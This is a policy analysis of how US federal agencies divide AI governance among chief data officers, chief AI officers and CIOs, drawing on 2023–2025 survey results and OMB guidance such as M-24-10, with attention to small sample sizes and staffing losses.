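Two yearly surveys cover CDOs' work, including how they share it with CAIOs. The Data Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes open data and evidence-based policy, runs one with the consulting firm Deloitte, and the CDO Council runs the other among its members. Each had 30 responses or fewer in 2025, so one answer can move a result by three or four percentage points.

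### The Data Foundation and Deloitte survey

The Data Foundation invited 189 CDOs, statistical officials and people with similar duties to take its 2025 survey, which ran from September to January. GovCIO Media & Research reported that only 12% answered, or about 23 people. Some press coverage, including Nextgov's *Agency data leads worry about staff capacity to tackle statutory requirements* (2026), mistakenly gives 189 as the number of respondents. The survey covers bureaus inside larger departments, so one department could supply several answers.

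According to the Data Foundation's *New Federal CDO Survey Reveals How Data Leaders are Navigating a Year* (2026), 30% of the 23 CDOs who responded, or about seven people, were also CAIOs. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 51%, and it was not random because CDOs chose whether to answer.

Earlier editions of the survey do not show a steady rise. The share of respondents who were also their agency's "AI official" was 19% in 2023, according to *Enabling Mission Success* (O'Toole 2023), and 13% in 2024, according to Government Technology's *Chief Data Officers Call for Governmentwide AI Strategy*. The later rise to 30% may be real, but in a group of 23 it amounts to only about four people. The respondents also change from year to year, and only 19% of those surveyed in 2022 took part again in 2023.

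In *Navigating Transition and Change* (Darris, 2026), 96% of CDOs said they worked with their agency's AI leadership at least monthly, and 70% did so weekly. They worked with AI leaders more often than with any other senior colleagues, and 64% were "very" or "completely" involved in setting data governance policies for AI.

These figures suggest close cooperation, but about seven of the respondents were AI leaders themselves, and it is unclear how they answered. If all seven reported working with AI leaders every week, only about nine of the other 16 CDOs did so. This uncertainty affects the monthly figure less, because at least 15 of those 16 must have had monthly contact.

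About 40% of the CDOs surveyed had lost six or more employees in 2025, and nearly 60% had five or fewer left, Nextgov reported. The survey's sponsors give different figures for the second group. Deloitte's *The 2025 Federal CDO Survey* reports 57%, as does Darris, while the Data Foundation's press release reports 48%, a difference of about two respondents.

| Share of CDOs | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
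| Also CAIO or "AI official" | 19% | 13% | 30% |
| Very small staff | 48% (fewer than five) | 36% or 40% (five or fewer) | 48% or 57% (five or fewer) |
| No contractors | 30% | 16% | About 33% |

The losses look steep compared with 2024, which may have been an unusually good year. In 2023, nearly half of respondents already had fewer than five employees, and almost as many had no contractors as in 2025. Nick Hart, the Data Foundation's president, told Nextgov that a team of five might still be larger than many CDOs reported in earlier surveys.

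Even so, an office this small would struggle to replace six people, which is why Hart called capacity a "sleeper risk." The losses were part of a much wider contraction. GAO reported that the workforce at 22 large agencies shrank by more than 11% between December 2024 and January 2026.

### The CDO Council's own survey

Adams and Hall report in *2025 CDO Council Survey Results* that the council's survey received 30 responses from 29 agencies, out of about 100 CDOs. Nine of the agencies were large, eight medium and 12 small. Participation fell from 42 responses in 2024 but was still higher than the Data Foundation's 12% participation.

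Some of the figures are inconsistent. The slides list 50 agencies by size for 2023, although the survey had only 35 responses that year. Adams and Hall also posted two versions of the 2025 slides, which differ by one in the number of CDOs counted as partners in modernizing data.

The council asked CDOs about their role in each area of work. A "primary accountable official" has formal authority over the area and answers for the results. A "partner" shares in decisions and contributes staff, money or expertise, but someone else is ultimately accountable. Many CDOs reported primary responsibility for data analytics, governance, modernization, policy, strategy and open data.

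AI is not on that list, but the CDO Council's summary of the results includes CAIOs among the officials CDOs need as partners. CDOs had described a larger role in AI two years earlier, in the council's 2023 survey. Government Executive's *AI is a rising priority for federal chief data officers* (2023) reports that 40% of 35 CDOs said they were the primary accountable official for AI and another 45% said they were partners, up from 25% each in 2022.

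That survey came out before OMB required agencies to appoint CAIOs, but agencies still needed someone to be responsible for AI. Many CDOs may since have handed that responsibility to a CAIO. The 2025 list includes only the most common answers, so it does not show how many CDOs are still accountable for AI.

The 2025 survey also included new questions on AI. Respondents stressed that responsible AI depends on well-governed data, and they wanted more shared practices, pilot projects and a central collection of AI strategy documents. A year earlier, one respondent had gone further and asked the council to keep advocating for "CDOs having a formal role within agency AI governance" (Gemechu and Bazydlo, *CDO Council Survey Results 2024*), though such a role would fall well short of control.

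### The case for data offices

Supporters of a larger role for CDOs usually point out that AI depends on data. "Data trust drives model trust", said Adita Karkera, the CDO of Deloitte's government consulting practice, at an event that Darris describes. Rob King, who was the Energy Department's CDO and the CDO Council's incoming vice chair in 2023, called data integration and other basic data work building blocks for ethical and explainable AI. King was also looking into using AI to classify and tag data, a job agencies had long neglected.

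Corinna Turbes, then director of the Data Foundation's Center for Data Policy, agreed that data and AI are closely related but said "they are not the same thing". She wanted a clearer division between what a data officer and an AI officer look out for, according to *Strengthening the Federal CDO* (O'Toole, 2024).

Turbes seems right. AI's dependence on data is a good reason to involve the data office in AI decisions, but not to have it make all of them. CDOs can also have influence without holding the AI post. About 14 respondents to the Data Foundation's 2025 survey were heavily involved in data policy for AI, but only about seven of all respondents were CAIOs. So at least seven CDOs had a large part in the work while someone else was CAIO.

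A second argument is that building on data offices' statutory mandate and existing committees would be quicker than starting again. M-24-10 let agencies use those committees as AI boards.

CDOs often doubt that they have enough authority. In 2024, almost half cited conflicting statutory or legal authorities (O'Toole, *Five Years of Progress and the Road Ahead*, 2024). Lack of authority was also among their main barriers in 2023, and Darris still listed authority as a need in 2026, when CDOs wanted the power to enforce data standards and not just advise on them. CDOs who cannot make a program office follow a data standard will also have trouble making it switch off an AI system.

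In the 2024 survey, some CDOs saw potential redundancy between data and AI responsibilities, though half considered the CAIO's mission highly complementary to their own. The share of CDOs who found their own responsibilities "very" or "completely" clear fell from 52% in 2022 to 33% in 2023 and about a quarter in 2024.

CDOs cited conflicts with CAIOs and CIOs as one reason for the confusion in 2024. But the largest drop came in 2023, before most agencies had a CAIO, so the new post cannot be the whole explanation. O'Toole suggested that the 2023 drop occurred because more of the respondents worked at lower levels of their departments, where OMB's guidance was less relevant.

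In 2025, 87% of CDOs said their responsibilities were at least "somewhat" clear, but 39% wanted OMB guidance on their responsibilities and authorities, and 52% wanted AI guidance tailored to their own agency. The survey's sponsors, the Data Foundation and Deloitte, recommended that agency leaders define the "distinct yet complementary" duties of CDOs, CIOs and CAIOs. The sponsors want more staff and authority for CDOs, but even they did not recommend putting CDOs in charge of AI governance.

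### The case for a separate AI officer

The main argument for a separate officer is that much of AI governance has little to do with managing data. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its response to 208 written submissions on the draft of M-24-10, describes a text-summarizing system that an agency might use on either news articles or applications for veterans' benefits. The second use needs very different testing, because a bad summary could cause someone to be denied a benefit. Good data management would not reveal that difference, because it depends on what the agency does with the output.

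M-24-10 gave this kind of work to the CAIO, who had to help monitor the performance of AI systems and work with civil rights and privacy officials to identify risky uses. Some commenters wanted CAIOs at agencies with a significant law enforcement mission to have expertise in civil rights, digital safety and technology ethics. The law does not require CDOs to have expertise in any of these areas.

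A CDO could still gain this expertise or hire people who have it, and some are already interested in these problems. In the council's 2025 survey, one respondent asked for information on successful ways to monitor bias and drift, the tendency of a model to become less accurate as conditions change. This answers the objection for that CDO, but not for data offices in general.

Procurement creates a further difficulty because a vendor may have trained its AI system on data that the agency's chief data officer has never managed. Some commenters suggested that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) limit its data requirements to data the agency itself contributes, for example when it adapts a vendor's model. OMB kept some requirements for vendors' data because flawed training data affect how a system performs. A data specialist would be well placed to judge a vendor's answers about its data,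 but the agency can get those answers only if its buyers ask for them.

Commenters also objected to dual-hatting. They accepted that an existing official might serve as CAIO at first, but only until agencies could create AI offices whose leaders had AI as their main job. OMB set no time limit. It replied that agencies vary in size, mission, budget and expertise, and that it wanted guidance all of them could apply.

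OMB's answer makes sense for a small commission with few AI systems. It is less convincing for a large department, because the memorandum already had separate rules for CFO Act agencies and OMB could have set a deadline for them alone. OMB instead loosened the requirement for those agencies slightly, from Young's draft wording that AI be "the CAIO's primary role" to "a primary role" in the final version. M-25-21 later dropped the requirement.

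Limited staffing strengthens the case for separating AI governance from data offices. A team of five that manages an agency's data inventory, publication and sharing has little time to run an AI risk program as well, and some CDOs told the Data Foundation that they might not meet their existing legal duties. But a separate AI office also needs employees, and the typical funding request in the Stanford white paper would pay for only a few, so it isn't clear that two very small offices would do better than one small office.

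In 2025, 61% of CDOs rated themselves "very" or "completely" successful, up from 43% in 2024, so the survey does not show that data offices are failing. But these are self-assessments, and the CDOs who were struggling most may have left or been too busy to respond. Still, the staff losses are a stronger argument against giving data offices more work without more people than against giving them AI governance in particular.

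Rank is a more serious problem at large agencies, where half of the CDOs in the 2024 council survey reported to the CIO, compared with a third at medium and small agencies. A CDO who became CAIO while still reporting to the CIO might have to bypass the CIO to advise the agency head on AI.

O'Toole reports that Karkera's remedy is to place the CDO's office where it signals more authority. An agency could do this, and it would also help with data governance, but it would probably mean taking the office away from the CIO, who may well object.

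### The case for the Chief Information Officer

OMB's draft of M-24-10 named CTOs and CDOs as examples of officials who could become CAIO, and the final memorandum added CIOs. OMB did not explain the change in its reply to the comments on CAIO qualifications.

There is still a practical case for making the CIO the CAIO. AI systems run on the agency's computers and networks, and the agency must authorize information systems before it uses them. Young wanted CAIOs to help other officials evaluate these authorizations in light of AI risks. If the CIO is also the CAIO, one person can handle both security and AI risk. The CIO also tends to be more senior than the CDO, which largely removes the problem of rank.

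OMB made a good argument for the other side when it rejected some commenters' proposal to build the AI rules into FedRAMP, the federal program for checking the security of cloud services. Its reason was that security controls apply broadly, while the risks of AI depend on how an agency uses it. A secure system can still reject valid benefit claims, so a CIO who is also CAIO has to run a second kind of review, with people who know the agency's programs.

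CDOs have mixed feelings about working under CIOs. In the 2023 Data Foundation survey, 56% said the relationship was highly complementary to their mission. Yet among those who reported to a CIO, 55% found the arrangement challenging and only 33% found it beneficial, down from 66% a year earlier. However, the 2023 figures come from about nine people and concern data work. A CIO might well give AI more attention than data because the White House has made AI a priority.

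### The case for a merged data and AI post

Taka Ariga, who was both chief data officer and chief AI officer at OPM, told GovCIO Media & Research that smaller and mid-sized organizations may have neither the legal authority nor the budget for another senior executive, so combining the jobs can be the practical choice. Hart also saw advantages for smaller agencies, since having one person in charge of both avoids slow negotiations between two offices and leaves decisions about adopting AI to someone who understands whether the data are good enough.

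Both also had reservations. Ariga warned that without clear authority and capable teams, combined posts can turn into "bureaucratic Jenga", with titles that exist mostly for show. Hart thought agencies were merging roles faster than they were providing resources, and pointed to a decline in CDOs' outside contacts. The share who worked with the private sector at least monthly fell from 72% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, and the share who engaged with the public fell from 40% to 28%.

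The survey cannot show that merged posts caused the decline, though Hart may be right about the workload. Many offices had also lost staff. Only about seven of the 23 respondents were both CDO and CAIO, which is too few for a fair comparison with the other CDOs.

Merging the posts could also undo some of the recent progress toward making CDO a job in its own right. The introduction to *The State of the Federal CDO Community* (2025), a Fed Gov Today podcast interview with CDO Council chair Kirsten Dalboe, describes the CDO job as once an extra duty for many officials and now becoming "a distinct and primary role". In the council's 2024 survey, 79% of respondents from large agencies said CDO was their primary responsibility, compared with 71% at medium agencies and 50% at small ones.

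A large department that merges the CDO and CAIO posts therefore risks turning a full-time data job back into a part-time one, just when its AI programs need better data. Small agencies risk less because half of their CDOs already had another main job, and some of them were CAIOs.
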